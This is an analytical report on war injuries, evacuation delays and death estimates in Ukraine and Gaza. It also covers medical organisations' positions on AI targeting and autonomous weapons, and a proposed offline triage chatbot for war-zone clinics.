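Russian military doctors interviewed about 6,000 wounded soldiers and attributed more than 75 percent of injuries in static phases of the fighting to drones, 20 percent to artillery and 4 percent to small arms, according to IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025). *Drones are changing the face of warfare, including battlefield medicine* (Price, 2026) cites estimates that drones cause more than 80 percent of casualties on both sides. The Russian doctors interviewed only survivors, so their figures don't show what share of deaths each weapon caused.

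Detailed Ukrainian figures are scarce. Noble Slave, a group that posts about medicine in the Ukrainian armed forces, described casualties from January to September 2024 caused by first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by live video. Of those who arrived alive, 22 percent had head or neck injuries, 19 percent leg injuries, 14 percent arm injuries and 8 percent burns. Another 19 percent had only an ear injury, such as a ruptured eardrum. Shertz cautions in *FPV Drone Casualties in Ukraine* that Noble Slave has not published how many patients the figures cover or how it collected the data.

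Shertz, an emergency physician, compares these figures with records of 116,000 Second World War casualties, of whom 25 percent had head or neck wounds and 53 percent had limb wounds. The share of head injuries is about as expected, but the share of limb injuries is surprisingly low. Counting mild cases may explain part of the gap. If the categories do not overlap, excluding patients with only ear injuries raises the limb share from 33 to 41 percent.

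Doctors who treat these soldiers describe worse wounds than in earlier wars. Lawry, Mani and colleagues interviewed informants about soldiers' injuries for *Qualitative assessment of combat-related injury patterns and injury prevention in Ukraine*. *Pattern of blast injuries*, a 2026 review, found that the wounds were more extensive than those in studies from Iraq and Afghanistan. Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, said that fewer wounded soldiers can return to duty because single minor wounds are becoming rarer (Ukrinform, *Fewer wounded soldiers returning to duty due to FPV drone injuries*). These accounts can help hospitals plan, but they do not provide injury rates.

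Two small case series from 2026 describe the aftermath of severe wounds. *War injuries and antimicrobial resistance* covers 17 Ukrainian patients who needed an average of 13 operations each. *Drone-Induced Midfacial Blast Injuries* follows soldiers for five years after drones shattered their facial bones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, often with burns and damage around the eyes. The bones healed without deep infection, but the soft tissue later shrank and left deformities. Both series cover patients who survived long enough for complex surgery, so they are weak evidence about the average casualty.

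Soldiers wear helmets and body armour and carry tourniquets, so their wounds are a poor guide to those of civilians. Wounds also depend on how the drone attacks. After a drone struck a bus in Kherson on 11 March 2026, patients told MSF (2026) that the explosives had gone off underneath it, which injured many passengers' legs. At least 20 people were hurt, including a medical worker on her way home from a shift.

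The 2026 review found that studies of current wars rarely give details of the explosion. Readers often cannot tell whether a drone's munition or a shell caused an injury, and no case series distinguishes between drones with terminal guidance and drones that a pilot steered all the way to the target.

### Trauma in Gaza's hospitals

*Patterns of war related trauma in Gaza during armed conflict* (El-Taji, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 78 foreign doctors and nurses who had worked in Gaza, mostly on deployments that ended between May 2024 and January 2025. Respondents had to answer within three months of leaving and use their logbooks or shift records. For each of 161 conditions, they chose a range of cases, such as 6 to 10, and the researchers counted the lowest number in that range.

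Burns made up 18.3 percent of the 23,726 injuries, leg injuries 17.9 percent and arm injuries 14.9 percent. More than a third of the burns went through the full thickness of the skin or deeper. In a separate count of 6,960 weapon injuries, explosives caused two thirds and firearms one third. El-Taji and colleagues compare the share caused by explosives with 31 percent among civilians in other recent conflicts.

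The survey's proportions are more reliable than its total. That total equals 72 percent of the roughly 33,000 injuries in World Health Organization records for the same period, and 78 visiting health workers are very unlikely to have treated that many. The survey counts injuries rather than patients, so someone with burns and two broken legs might add three to the total. The mix of respondents also affects the results, since the six plastic surgeons probably saw an unusually high number of burns. The survey omits people who died before reaching a hospital, and it excluded Palestinian staff, partly out of concern for their safety.

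El-Taji and colleagues think the burns are consistent with incendiary and fuel-air weapons. But the respondents didn't record which munitions caused the wounds, and a bombed house that catches fire can also cause deep burns. The explosives category also combines aircraft bombs, shells and drones.

### Delayed evacuation

Drones can make a wound worse by keeping rescuers away. ArmyInform's *Drone warfare is changing medicine* (2025) reported that attackers struck at any movement in areas 10 to 20 kilometres long along parts of the Ukrainian front in 2025. Censor.NET's *Over 75% of Russian occupiers’ injuries are caused by Ukrainian UAV strikes* reported that Russian doctors found the time before a wounded soldier reached surgery had tripled to 14.5 hours, which implies it was previously a little under five hours.

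*Psychological sequelae of drone attacks* (Bonvie, Matta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-year-old Ukrainian soldier who lost the use of his legs when a drone dropped munitions on him. His comrades applied tourniquets but could not move him because reconnaissance drones stayed overhead. When they tried again, a drone spotted them and more munitions fell. They got him out after 14 hours, in the dark, and surgeons amputated both legs.

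A tourniquet stops bleeding by cutting off the blood supply, and muscle may begin to die after about three hours. When a doctor releases the tourniquet, the returning blood carries the breakdown products of dead muscle to the kidneys, which can fail. Ukrainian procedure therefore recommends loosening or replacing a tourniquet every two to three hours. In the summer of 2023 only physicians were allowed to do this, and soldiers pinned down by drones rarely have a physician with them.

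*Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release* (Lukiianchuk, Barg and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from June to August 2023 for 120 soldiers with leg wounds and prolonged tourniquet use, in some cases for more than six hours. One group received kidney-protecting fluids before surgeons removed the tourniquet, and the other received them afterwards. With early treatment, the odds of dialysis and amputation were about two thirds lower, and the odds of death were about three quarters lower.

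Those differences became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' condition on arrival. Doctors had not assigned the treatments at random, and with 120 patients a few deaths can change the result. The study also has no comparison group of soldiers who reached surgery quickly, so it cannot measure how much harm the delay caused.

Published amputation rates range from about 3 to 85 percent because they cover very different patients. One low figure comes from *Negative pressure wound therapy for combat-related extremity vascular injuries*, which covers patients in a specialist hospital. The highest comes from Humeniuk in CEPA's *Combat medicine*.

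| Ukrainian patients | Amputations | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2,496 casualties with tourniquets, 2014–2022, cited by Lukiianchuk and colleagues | 3.7% | The period ends before small attack drones became common |
| 69 with damaged limb vessels, in *Negative pressure wound therapy for combat-related extremity vascular injuries* | 2.9%, after initial surgery | They had survived to reach specialist care |
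| 17 with severe wounds, in *War injuries and antimicrobial resistance* | 18%, after initial surgery | Three patients make up the whole percentage |
| Those with diagnosed tourniquet syndrome, in CEPA | Up to 85% | The diagnosis selects limbs that are already badly damaged |

Delays also have causes other than drones. Volunteer health workers interviewed for *A qualitative assessment of Ukraine’s trauma system during the Russian conflict* blamed weak organisation and the lack of air transport. Even without small drones, ordinary air defences would put a helicopter near the front in great danger.

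Evacuation delays also distort hospital data on wounds. In *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026), a Ukrainian medic says wounds to the head, chest or groin are often the deadliest because a tourniquet cannot stop the bleeding. In a hypothetical group of 100 casualties, 60 have limb wounds and 40 have wounds elsewhere. If evacuation is quick and 54 of the first group and 30 of the second survive the journey, limb wounds make up 64 percent of arrivals. If it is slow and only 48 and 10 survive, the share rises to 83 percent. A surgeon would see proportionally fewer chest wounds even though the drones had hit people in the same places.

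Medical care has adapted by dispersing and moving underground. MedGlobal, a medical aid organisation, describes mobile clinics and underground stabilisation points, where staff control bleeding before patients are taken elsewhere. It also reports delays for civilians after attacks on ambulances. The Ukrainian army uses ground robots to fetch some of its wounded, but civilians in riverside villages probably don't have this service. The figures on tourniquets and hours of delay all come from soldiers, and the evidence for civilians consists mainly of individual accounts, such as the one about the man who bled to death in Poniativka.

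### Two estimates of deaths in Gaza

Hospital studies cannot establish how many people a war has killed. Researchers have used two methods to estimate deaths in Gaza that do not depend on finding every body.

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used capture-recapture analysis to estimate the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between lists. If a list of obituaries includes a third of the people on a hospital list, it probably includes about a third of all the dead. The reasoning is the same as for the two databases of attacks on health care.

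Estimating total deaths from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list does not change the chance of being on the other. Jamaluddine and colleagues therefore used three lists: the Gaza health ministry's hospital records, its online survey and obituaries on social media. They fitted several statistical models of how the lists might depend on each other and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's count was 41 percent lower.

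Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate depended partly on the ministry's data. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, told the NZ Herald that the analysis convinced him the real number was higher than the official one, but that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested.

Spagat also led a household survey, reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They listed everyone who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each person. Making the list first reduces the temptation to add dead relatives from other households. The researchers weighted the answers to match the pre-war population by age, sex, region and household size.

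The survey found 393 violent deaths among 9,729 people, so each represents roughly 190 deaths in the whole population. It estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had counted 49,090. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56 percent of the estimated deaths, close to the ministry's 54 percent.

| Possible error in the survey | Effect on the estimate of 75,200 |
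|---|---|
| Households with no surviving adult could not answer | Too low, by an unknown amount |
| Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, and sampled people displaced from there | Probably too low, by 7 to 27 percent in plausible scenarios |
| The main estimate treats about 12,200 missing people as alive | Too low if some are dead |
| One team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths | 64,100 without that team's data |

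The interview team that recorded the most deaths had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and the researchers found no sign of bad data. Even without that team's interviews, the estimate remains well above the ministry's count. Two methods with different weaknesses both found that the ministry had missed more than a third of violent deaths, which makes an undercount very likely. By February 2026 the ministry's count had passed 72,000, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026). Scaling that number up by the same proportion would be risky, because the ministry may have since added earlier deaths that it had missed.

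Neither estimate separates fighters from civilians. The survey estimates 32,900 violent deaths among men aged 18 to 64, a group that includes both. It also did not record where people died or whether a bomb or a bullet killed them, so nobody can match the deaths to particular strikes.

Estimating the risk to one profession is even harder because it depends on how many people belong to it. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* compares the deaths of 11 health workers in the first week of the war with deaths among all adults. Health workers' risk was 0.64 times that of other adults if Gaza had 17,109 health workers, as the Palestinian statistics bureau's figure implies, but 1.53 times if it had 7,065, the health ministry's figure. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include equal risk, so that week's deaths don't establish whether health workers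 were in greater danger.

MSF (2025) surveyed its staff in Gaza and their families. Most of the violent deaths they reported were on the ministry's list, but none of the non-violent deaths were. Although MSF staff are not typical of the population, the finding supports the list as a record of violent deaths and shows that it cannot be used to measure indirect ones.

### Closed services and indirect deaths

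Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths in Gaza. They subtracted the roughly 7,700 expected without the war, leaving about 8,540 excess deaths, or one for every nine violent deaths. Earlier projections had put indirect deaths at four times the number of violent deaths.

Other wars have had much higher ratios of nonviolent to violent deaths. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* (Levy, 2025) cites studies attributing about 95 percent of deaths in the Congolese civil war, and more than 80 percent of excess deaths in Darfur between 2004 and 2008, to causes other than violence. Gaza had better health care before the war, and most of its people lived close to a hospital. The survey also ended before monitors declared a famine in August 2025, and deaths from untreated disease can continue for years. Its ratio covers only the first 15 months, when bombing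 was unusually intense.

A small group can face very high risks while adding few deaths to the overall total. Spagat and colleagues cite a finding that about 40 percent of Gaza's 1,000 to 2,000 dialysis patients died or left, which would add at most 400 to 800 deaths. *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime* projects that deaths from chronic disease at least doubled in the war's first ten months, mostly from heart attacks, and finds substantial risk for people who need insulin. That result is based on assumptions about lost treatment, not on counted deaths. The foreign health workers in El-Taji's survey also reported 4,188 people with chronic disease who needed long-term treatment and 1,002 cases of malnutrition.

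In Ukraine, half the respondents in World Health Organization surveys in September and December 2022 reported at least one barrier to care, according to Levy. The share who couldn't get a medicine they needed fell from 22 to 11 percent between the surveys. Most of the country was far from the front, so national averages probably understate the barriers in places near it, such as Kherson.

Children who miss vaccinations may fall ill long after a clinic closes. Levy reports about 23,600 suspected measles cases in northern Syria in 2017 and 2018, compared with 3,193 in the whole country during the decade before the war. Displacement and crowding also helped the disease spread, so not every case resulted from an attack on a clinic.

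### Fear and mental health

People can hear small drones coming, and clinicians in Ukraine have begun to call the lasting fear of them "dronophobia". Bonvie and colleagues report that soldiers on leave keep their curtains closed and lights dim hundreds of miles from the front. Some avoid protective headphones because they might miss the sound of a drone, and others refuse to travel in military vehicles. Insomnia and nightmares are common, particularly after attacks at dusk or at night. The soldier who lost his legs developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which worsened when he saw the attackers' video of him on social media. After treatment he no longer met the criteria for PTSD but was still afraid of drones.

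These observations come from patients who sought or needed psychiatric care, so they do not show how common such symptoms are. *Beyond the Battlefield*, a study of health across Ukraine, reports measured rates of 26.2 percent for PTSD, 43.6 percent for depression, 22.8 percent for anxiety and 36.7 percent for insomnia. It also records 1,934 drone attacks between February 2022 and December 2023, before the campaign against civilians in Kherson began. But Ukrainians also experienced shelling, bereavement and displacement in those years, so the rates cannot be attributed to drones.

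Many settlements along about 400 kilometres of the lower Dnipro still have between 20 and 50 percent of their pre-war population, according to Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025). Nobody appears to have measured how many of these residents put off going to a clinic because of drones. A survey could measure this, but it would have to separate fear of drones from other reasons, such as a closed clinic or a bus that no longer runs.

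The evidence on health workers' distress is also mostly descriptive. MSF reports that its staff in Gaza treated mass casualties daily while being displaced several times, and that many lived in tents. The survey recorded a sharp rise in deaths among their relatives but did not measure depression or PTSD.

### Why these studies cannot isolate the effect of AI

Comparing Gaza's hospital records before and after the army adopted Lavender would not isolate Lavender's effect, because the army also relaxed its limits on civilian deaths, dropped more bombs and restricted supplies. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* (Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad, 2024) compares Israel's wars in Gaza from 2008 to 2023, but a worse ratio in the latest war could result from any of these changes. The same problem arises in Ukraine, where guidance software spread while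 both armies were also building more drones, fitting fibre-optic cables and changing how they evacuated the wounded.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know the time, coordinates, weapon, type of target and expected civilian deaths for every strike. They would also need to know whether software found the target, ranked it or guided the weapon. They would then have to link each strike to independent evidence of who died or needed treatment. Household surveys could help if interviewers asked for the date and place of each death.

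Researchers would also need similar strikes without AI for comparison. Comparing all strikes made with AI to all those made without it could mislead. If software mostly proposes family homes while analysts propose tunnels, strikes with AI will kill more civilians even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Units receive new software at different times, so a better study would compare the change in civilian harm caused by units that had just received it with the change over the same months for units still waiting, provided both were fighting in similar conditions.

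Randomising bombing would be unethical, but a military could randomly select some AI-proposed targets for an extra independent check before approval. The check could only add protection, and the proportion of targets that failed it would give an error rate.

A large air campaign can include enough strikes to compare civilian harm with and without AI. If 10 percent of strikes without AI harmed civilians and 8 percent of those with AI did, researchers would need about 3,200 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. But researchers lack access to the records and reliable information about who was at each site.

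### More strikes with less harm each

Even a perfect comparison of individual strikes could give the wrong answer about total harm, which equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. With invented numbers:

Without AI: 100 strikes × 2 civilian deaths each = 200 deaths.
With AI: 300 strikes × 1 civilian death each = 300 deaths.

In this example, AI halves the deaths per strike, as its supporters hope, but total deaths rise by half. If AI allows ten times as many strikes, as CSIS estimates for Maven, deaths per strike would have to fall by at least 90 percent to keep total deaths from rising.

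The extra strikes might also shorten a war, or hit targets that the force would otherwise have bombed a week later, so researchers should compare deaths over a whole campaign rather than a single day. But a faster pace of strikes can itself cause harm when hospitals are full. In El-Taji's survey, 77 percent of health workers had dealt with 5 to 10 trauma patients at once, and 18 percent with more than 10. A hospital with two operating tables may be able to treat ten patients in time if they arrive over a day, but some may die waiting if all ten arrive within an hour.

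## What medical organisations ask for and why

Medical organisations have detailed policies on attacks against hospitals, and many have recently written policies on AI in patient care. Few have a policy on AI in war. Individual doctors have gone further in journal articles, but they speak only for themselves.

### Formal positions

The World Medical Association represents more than 10 million physicians through 117 member organisations, its new president said in an October speech (World Medical Association, 2026). The president described attacks on hospitals as part of a crisis in doctors' working conditions, and listed AI separately, as a matter of patient privacy, biased algorithms and unequal access to technology.

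The World Medical Association's *Statement on Weapons of Warfare and Their Relation to Life and Health* (1996), last revised in 2016, calls it "abhorrent" to develop, make or sell weapons for use against people. International humanitarian law forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering but does not define those terms, so the statement proposes that doctors help to set objective criteria based on what weapons do to health. It notes that no such criteria are in common use. The statement does not mention AI. Criteria based on wounds would be hard to apply to AI because software can change who gets hit and how often without changing the kind of wound a weapon causes.

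At its assembly in Porto in October 2025, the World Medical Association (WMA) adopted 21 policies, including one that requires AI in medical care to augment human judgement and not replace it (*World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, 2025). The WMA's *Activity Report to the 232nd WMA Council Session* (2026), which covers the next five months, lists only health-care projects under AI. The WMA's *Council Resolution on Escalating Global Armed Conflict and Violence and Restoring Peace* (April 2026) condemns attacks on health workers and calls for diplomacy, but does not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

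The International Council of Nurses speaks on these subjects partly through the World Health Professions Alliance, which also includes the World Medical Association and organisations from three other professions. The alliance's *Ten Years of UN Security Council Resolution 2286* (2026) calls on states to investigate attacks on health care and hold those responsible to account. Howard Catton, who heads the nurses' council and chairs the alliance, called such attacks "an attack on humanity itself". The text does not mention AI. The alliance addressed AI that month in a joint statement to the World Health Assembly, delivered by the World Medical Association, but the statement was about the relationship between patients and health professionals.

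International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of medical groups in 56 countries, has called for a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons. The UN Secretary-General had asked for views on autonomous weapons in general, but IPPNW's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) deals with the command systems through which leaders order a nuclear launch. It cites the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile to be false and did not act on it.

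A human veto over nuclear launches is worth having even if the person holding it is often wrong, because one mistaken launch could kill millions. This argument does not require people to judge better than machines. Petrov's decision does not show that they generally do, since the crew of the USS Vincennes overruled a system that was right.

IPPNW set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat in October 2025, and on its website it tells the nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into their command systems. But in the IPPNW newsletter *Vital Signs* (2026), the neurosurgeon Ruth Mitchell, IPPNW's chair, says that this integration is well underway and "cannot be reversed", which would make that request too late. She says that states must therefore eliminate their nuclear weapons.

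Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) asks armies and governments to change how they behave, whatever technology they use. MSF's *States are failing to protect civilians and medical care during war* calls on them to build the protection of medical work into military doctrine and decision-making, accept independent fact-finding missions and share the results of their own investigations. A debate and an opinion article linked to MSF address AI directly, but neither is MSF policy. MSF's think tank hosted the debate, *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war*, with two researchers, Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025). In the article, L'Homme and Perez, one of whom studied military AI as an intern at MSF's Geneva research unit, argue that talk of precision creates an illusion of "surgical" violence and that AI may make it easier to resort to force.

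Physicians for Human Rights has documented strikes on first responders in Lebanon and argued that drone operators in Ukraine use their drones' precision to kill medical staff. This work concerns how people used their weapons rather than AI as such.

The American Medical Association supports bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and adopted its first policy on AI in medicine in 2018. Javorsky, Tegmark and Helfand cite both positions in *Lethal autonomous weapons*, a 2019 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, but call the medical community "conspicuously absent" from the debate on autonomous weapons.

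The Australian Medical Students' Association has since taken a position in its policy *War and Armed Conflict* (2026). The policy's summary says that nobody should ever deploy "autonomous AI weapons" and that anyone who has them should destroy them, but its numbered demands to governments and the UN name only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A short background paragraph mentions AI drones in Ukraine and Israel and raises the question of who is responsible when people rely on AI for decisions in combat. That question concerns decision support, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

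### The joint call of May 2026

On 3 May 2026, ten years after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2286, the leaders of MSF, the ICRC and the World Health Organization issued a joint call, *States should uphold and strengthen the protection of medical care*. It does not mention AI, drones or autonomous weapons, although the ICRC has a separate position on autonomous weapons.

They asked states for seven things. They want states to act on their existing commitments, including the results of a diplomatic initiative on protecting hospitals, and to write the protection of health care into doctrine and rules of engagement. They also want states to strengthen their own laws, pay for protective measures, and put pressure on other warring parties, including those the states support. The last two requests are for swift, impartial investigations of attacks and regular public reports on progress.

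Several of these measures would apply to AI without naming it. Rules of engagement could forbid officers from approving a target until the software has checked it against current hospital coordinates. Impartial investigators could demand the logs that record who dismissed a warning. General wording also prevents disputes over whether software was involved from delaying help for a bombed hospital. But it could also let a government report full compliance without examining its targeting software.

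### Appeals by individual doctors

In the BMJ editorial, Emilia Javorsky (who directed Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons), the physicist Max Tegmark and Ira Helfand (then co-president of IPPNW) urged health professionals to help prevent weapons that remove human control over lethal force. They expected such weapons to be cheap, easy to mass-produce and soon available on black markets, and they expected that nobody would be clearly responsible when the weapons killed civilians by mistake.

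Twelve days earlier, health professionals had called for an international ban in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019). It has 276 signatures, some from people outside the health professions, so it is weak evidence of what doctors in general think. Javorsky was also the contact for the letter, so the letter and the editorial were parts of one campaign. Helfand's successors continued the argument in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which lists lethal autonomous weapons among the ways AI could harm health. So IPPNW's leaders have gone further in journals than the federation did in its submission to the UN.

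*AI warfare demands a new era of humanitarian law*, a 2026 BMJ article, focuses more on software that helps people choose targets. It describes algorithms that use phone-location data to estimate the probability that someone is an adversary. The article argues that when an army combines these scores with a doctrine of destroying civilian infrastructure to eliminate one target, "precision strikes" are not meant to spare the innocent. Its main example is the American campaign against Iran, which struck roughly 2,000 targets and reportedly killed more than 1,100 civilians in four days.

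Those figures do not separate strikes planned with AI from other strikes, so they cannot show how many deaths depended on AI. The article also says that the bombing of the Minab school killed more than 150 students, whereas the UN mission counted 123 children among the dead. Its point about doctrine is better supported, because according to the officers' testimony, the number of civilian deaths permitted in Gaza mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the list.

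The article and the joint call also disagree about the law. The three leaders blame "a failure of political will" rather than the law. The Minab case supports their view, because existing rules already required planners to check whether the building was still military. The case for new rules is stronger for autonomous weapons, where states disagree about how much human judgement the law requires.

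### Prevention and the earlier weapons bans

Doctors have the most reason to prevent injuries they cannot treat. Beyond Nuclear's *World Medical Association reaffirms its opposition to nuclear weapons* (2018) reports that the association applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in 2018. It argued that physicians have a duty to work to eliminate these weapons because no meaningful medical response to a nuclear attack is possible.

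The same reasoning is weaker for drones and AI target lists, because surgeons can save many of the wounded. It is stronger when casualties arrive faster than surgeons can treat them, or when drones keep ambulances away for hours. Both can happen without AI, though software that speeds up strikes could make it more common for casualties to outpace surgeons.

Javorsky and colleagues point to doctors' record in earlier campaigns, saying that IPPNW, working with doctors' and nurses' associations, public health groups and the Red Cross, was central to the discussions that led to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Helfand was describing his own organisation's success, and many governments and other campaigners also worked for that treaty. But medical evidence clearly mattered in several bans, and comparing them shows what is missing for AI.

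| Weapon | What doctors could show | Treaty banning it |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Permanent damage to the eyes | 1995, before armies had used them widely |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Years of amputations and other characteristic wounds | 1997, after decades of use |
| Nuclear weapons | More burned, crushed and irradiated patients than any health system could treat | 2017, without the nuclear-armed states |
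| Autonomous weapons | No characteristic injury | None |

A surgeon could show an X-ray of a mine injury and say what had caused it, but nobody can tell from an injury whether software selected the target. Doctors can still describe what happens to patients after drone attacks. That evidence counts equally against drones that people steer, which no major medical body has proposed to ban separately.

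The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent, because states agreed to it before there were thousands of victims. Javorsky and colleagues argue that armies rarely give up a class of weapon once they use it, so prevention has to come early. That argument was persuasive in 2019, but Russia has since probably used drones that select their own targets, as the V2U wreckage suggests, and the parts are cheap and civilian. States could still agree on a ban, as they did with landmines, but they would now have to persuade armies to give up these weapons.

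The editorial's proposed ban covers only weapons that attack without direct human supervision and involvement. A person approves each target in Maven and Lavender, so the ban would have changed nothing in Minab or in the strikes on homes in Gaza. To address those cases, medical organisations would need to make demands about the time and information the approving officer has, which most of their appeals don't do.

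### What doctors know about automated decisions

Supporters also say that doctors have more specific expertise, which comes from working with AI. Javorsky and colleagues say that doctors have learned from clinical AI how valuable it is to have a person who notices anomalies, weak data and context. They ask how an algorithm can replace human judgement in decisions to kill if it may not replace a doctor in treating patients.

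Doctors can speak with authority about false alarms, automation bias and the need to test a tool where people will use it. Their expertise doesn't cover radar signatures or target recognition, so they have no special authority on whether a given drone can tell a tank from a tractor. Hospital software also works in easier conditions than military software, because nobody tries to jam or deceive it and staff often find out later whether a diagnosis was right.

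Clinical evidence can also weaken the case against autonomous weapons. AI now matches specialists in parts of medical imaging, according to *AI is already in the theatre of war* (Prigg, Robinson and colleagues, 2026). If the case rested on human superiority, better software would eventually defeat it. The open letter avoids this problem by arguing that people should never cede the decision to take a life to algorithms. This is a moral claim, and medical training gives doctors no special authority on it. But it does explain why someone could accept an algorithm that reads scans and reject one that selects people to kill. Scan-reading is meant to benefit the patient, who can usually refuse it.

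### Medical neutrality

Medical neutrality is the principle that health workers should treat patients according to need, not allegiance, and that warring parties should let them do so. The World Medical Association's *Regulations in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Situations of Violence* (1956) says that physicians' primary obligation is to their patients.

AI could threaten medical neutrality if it treats a surgeon's contact with wounded fighters as a sign that she is one of them. The 2026 BMJ article mentions algorithmic targeting alongside the killing of doctors and ambulance crews, and says the killings make "a mockery of medical neutrality". The strongest reply is that attackers have long violated neutrality without AI. Removing AI from targeting would not have protected the ambulances in Kherson, which pilots watched on a screen and attacked, or the hospital in Kunduz, which the human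 crew of an AC-130 destroyed.

Campaigning can also threaten an aid organisation's neutrality. The organisation needs armies to let its ambulances through checkpoints, and a commander may be less willing to do so if it has publicly condemned his weapons. Medical bodies have this concern even about peace work. The doctors' and nurses' associations, the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières jointly asked for more clarity about the World Health Organization's Global Health and Peace Initiative, to ensure that the initiative would not compromise impartial care.

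Silence can also look partisan. In May 2026 the People's Health Movement (2026) called on the doctors' association to suspend its Israeli member, which it accused of failing for decades to uphold medical ethics and international humanitarian law. The association had already urged Israel to respect the Geneva Conventions and guarantee a fair trial for a detained hospital director from Gaza. A medical body would enter this dispute if it criticised Lavender by name, but would be accused of favouring Israel if it discussed only Russian drones.

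Medical organisations can more easily stay neutral when they ask for rules that bind every army. They can ask all forces to keep hospital coordinates in their targeting software, or to preserve the records of each approval, without judging who is right in a war. Aid workers inside a war zone could leave even these demands to organisations that have no staff passing through its checkpoints.

### Health data as a source of targets

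Medical records contain information useful to military intelligence, including names, phone numbers, addresses, and the dates and types of wounds. A list of men treated for gunshot wounds after a battle would help an army find fighters, but the list would also include bystanders. Prigg and colleagues warn of the "weaponisation of health data" and want clinical systems in war zones to collect as little identifying information as possible and to encrypt it.

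The World Medical Association is revising the Declaration of Taipei, its ethical rules for health databases, partly because AI makes it easier to link records from different places. It notes that the risks often come from commercial, administrative or political misuse rather than research. A ban on using health records to select targets would fit well in the revision, but the association's account of the work does not mention one.

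There is no public evidence that an army has fed hospital records into an AI targeting system. An army can collect all of Lavender's reported inputs without entering a hospital. Strict limits on data would also create problems for patients, since surgeons need to know what treatment colleagues have already given, and families search hospital lists for missing relatives. The limits would also make it harder to document attacks, which the same medical bodies want better recorded. One practical compromise is to keep treatment notes with the patient and send researchers only the injury, the approximate place and the date.

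### Training clinicians for AI-enabled war

Military doctors are in a different position because their own forces will use AI and face enemies who use it, whatever civilian associations recommend. In *Readying Military Medicine for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a commentary in *Military Medicine*, Cole, Simmons and colleagues (2025) argue that medical training and doctrine have fallen behind AI-enhanced targeting, autonomous weapons and attacks on digital networks. They do not ask for a ban but want medical training to include AI scenarios in realistic simulation exercises, practice in working with AI, ethical education, and the care of data as a clinical skill.

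An exercise might test whether a medical team notices that an enemy has altered a casualty list or that an AI triage tool has ranked one patient wrongly. The errors should be rare, as they would be in real use.

Cole and colleagues recommend such training but offer no trial showing that it saves lives. The best-documented medical problems at the Ukrainian front, late evacuation and tourniquets left on too long, are the same whether a pilot or software steers the drone. If training time is short, a day spent learning to manage a tourniquet during a 14-hour delay will probably help more patients than a day on AI.

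Doctors have always had to treat wounds from weapons they oppose, and leaving medics untrained does not help wounded soldiers. Medical staff therefore need to prepare for AI-enabled war, even though civilian campaigners may object that this makes it seem normal. But commanders should not cite better medical preparation as a reason to accept more dangerous weapons.

### A clinical chatbot for war zones

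Prigg and colleagues, who include a doctor with first-hand experience of the war in north-western Syria, want to use AI to help patients. They describe a small hospital in Idlib with no surgeon on site. A woman needed a caesarean section, a man was bleeding into his abdomen, and a child hit in an airstrike needed a leg amputated. Both intensive care beds were full when another man arrived with a brain haemorrhage. The staff also had reason to think the hospital would be bombed.

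One proposal would use a chatbot for the first stage of care and a remote specialist for the second. The chatbot would ask for the patient's age and sex, the time and cause of the injury, the wounds, the vital signs and the treatment so far. It would then guide the clinician through an approved protocol, for example for severe bleeding or a child's drug dose, citing the step it relied on and listing what remained uncertain. It would also write a summary for the specialist, who would make the recommendations and take responsibility for them. Doctors abroad have already supervised intensive care in Syria, mostly over WhatsApp, but they spend much of their time piecing together the details of each case.

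The chatbot would answer only from a fixed library of clinical guidance and refer any other question to the specialist. It would work offline and refuse requests that support targeting, interrogation or profiling. Refusals would not protect records already on the phone, because a soldier who seizes it and forces a doctor to unlock it can read them without using the chatbot. Storing less data is therefore a more reliable safeguard.

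The chatbot could not make the hardest decisions in Idlib. A protocol can cover how to control bleeding, but not whether to take a ventilator from a young woman with almost no chance of survival, or when to evacuate the building. The chatbot would pass such questions to a specialist, who may be unreachable when the network is down. Prigg and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest challenge in their example was making irreversible choices under uncertainty, danger and isolation, not just a lack of clinical knowledge. A tool that saved ten minutes on the routine parts of each case could still give staff more time for those choices.

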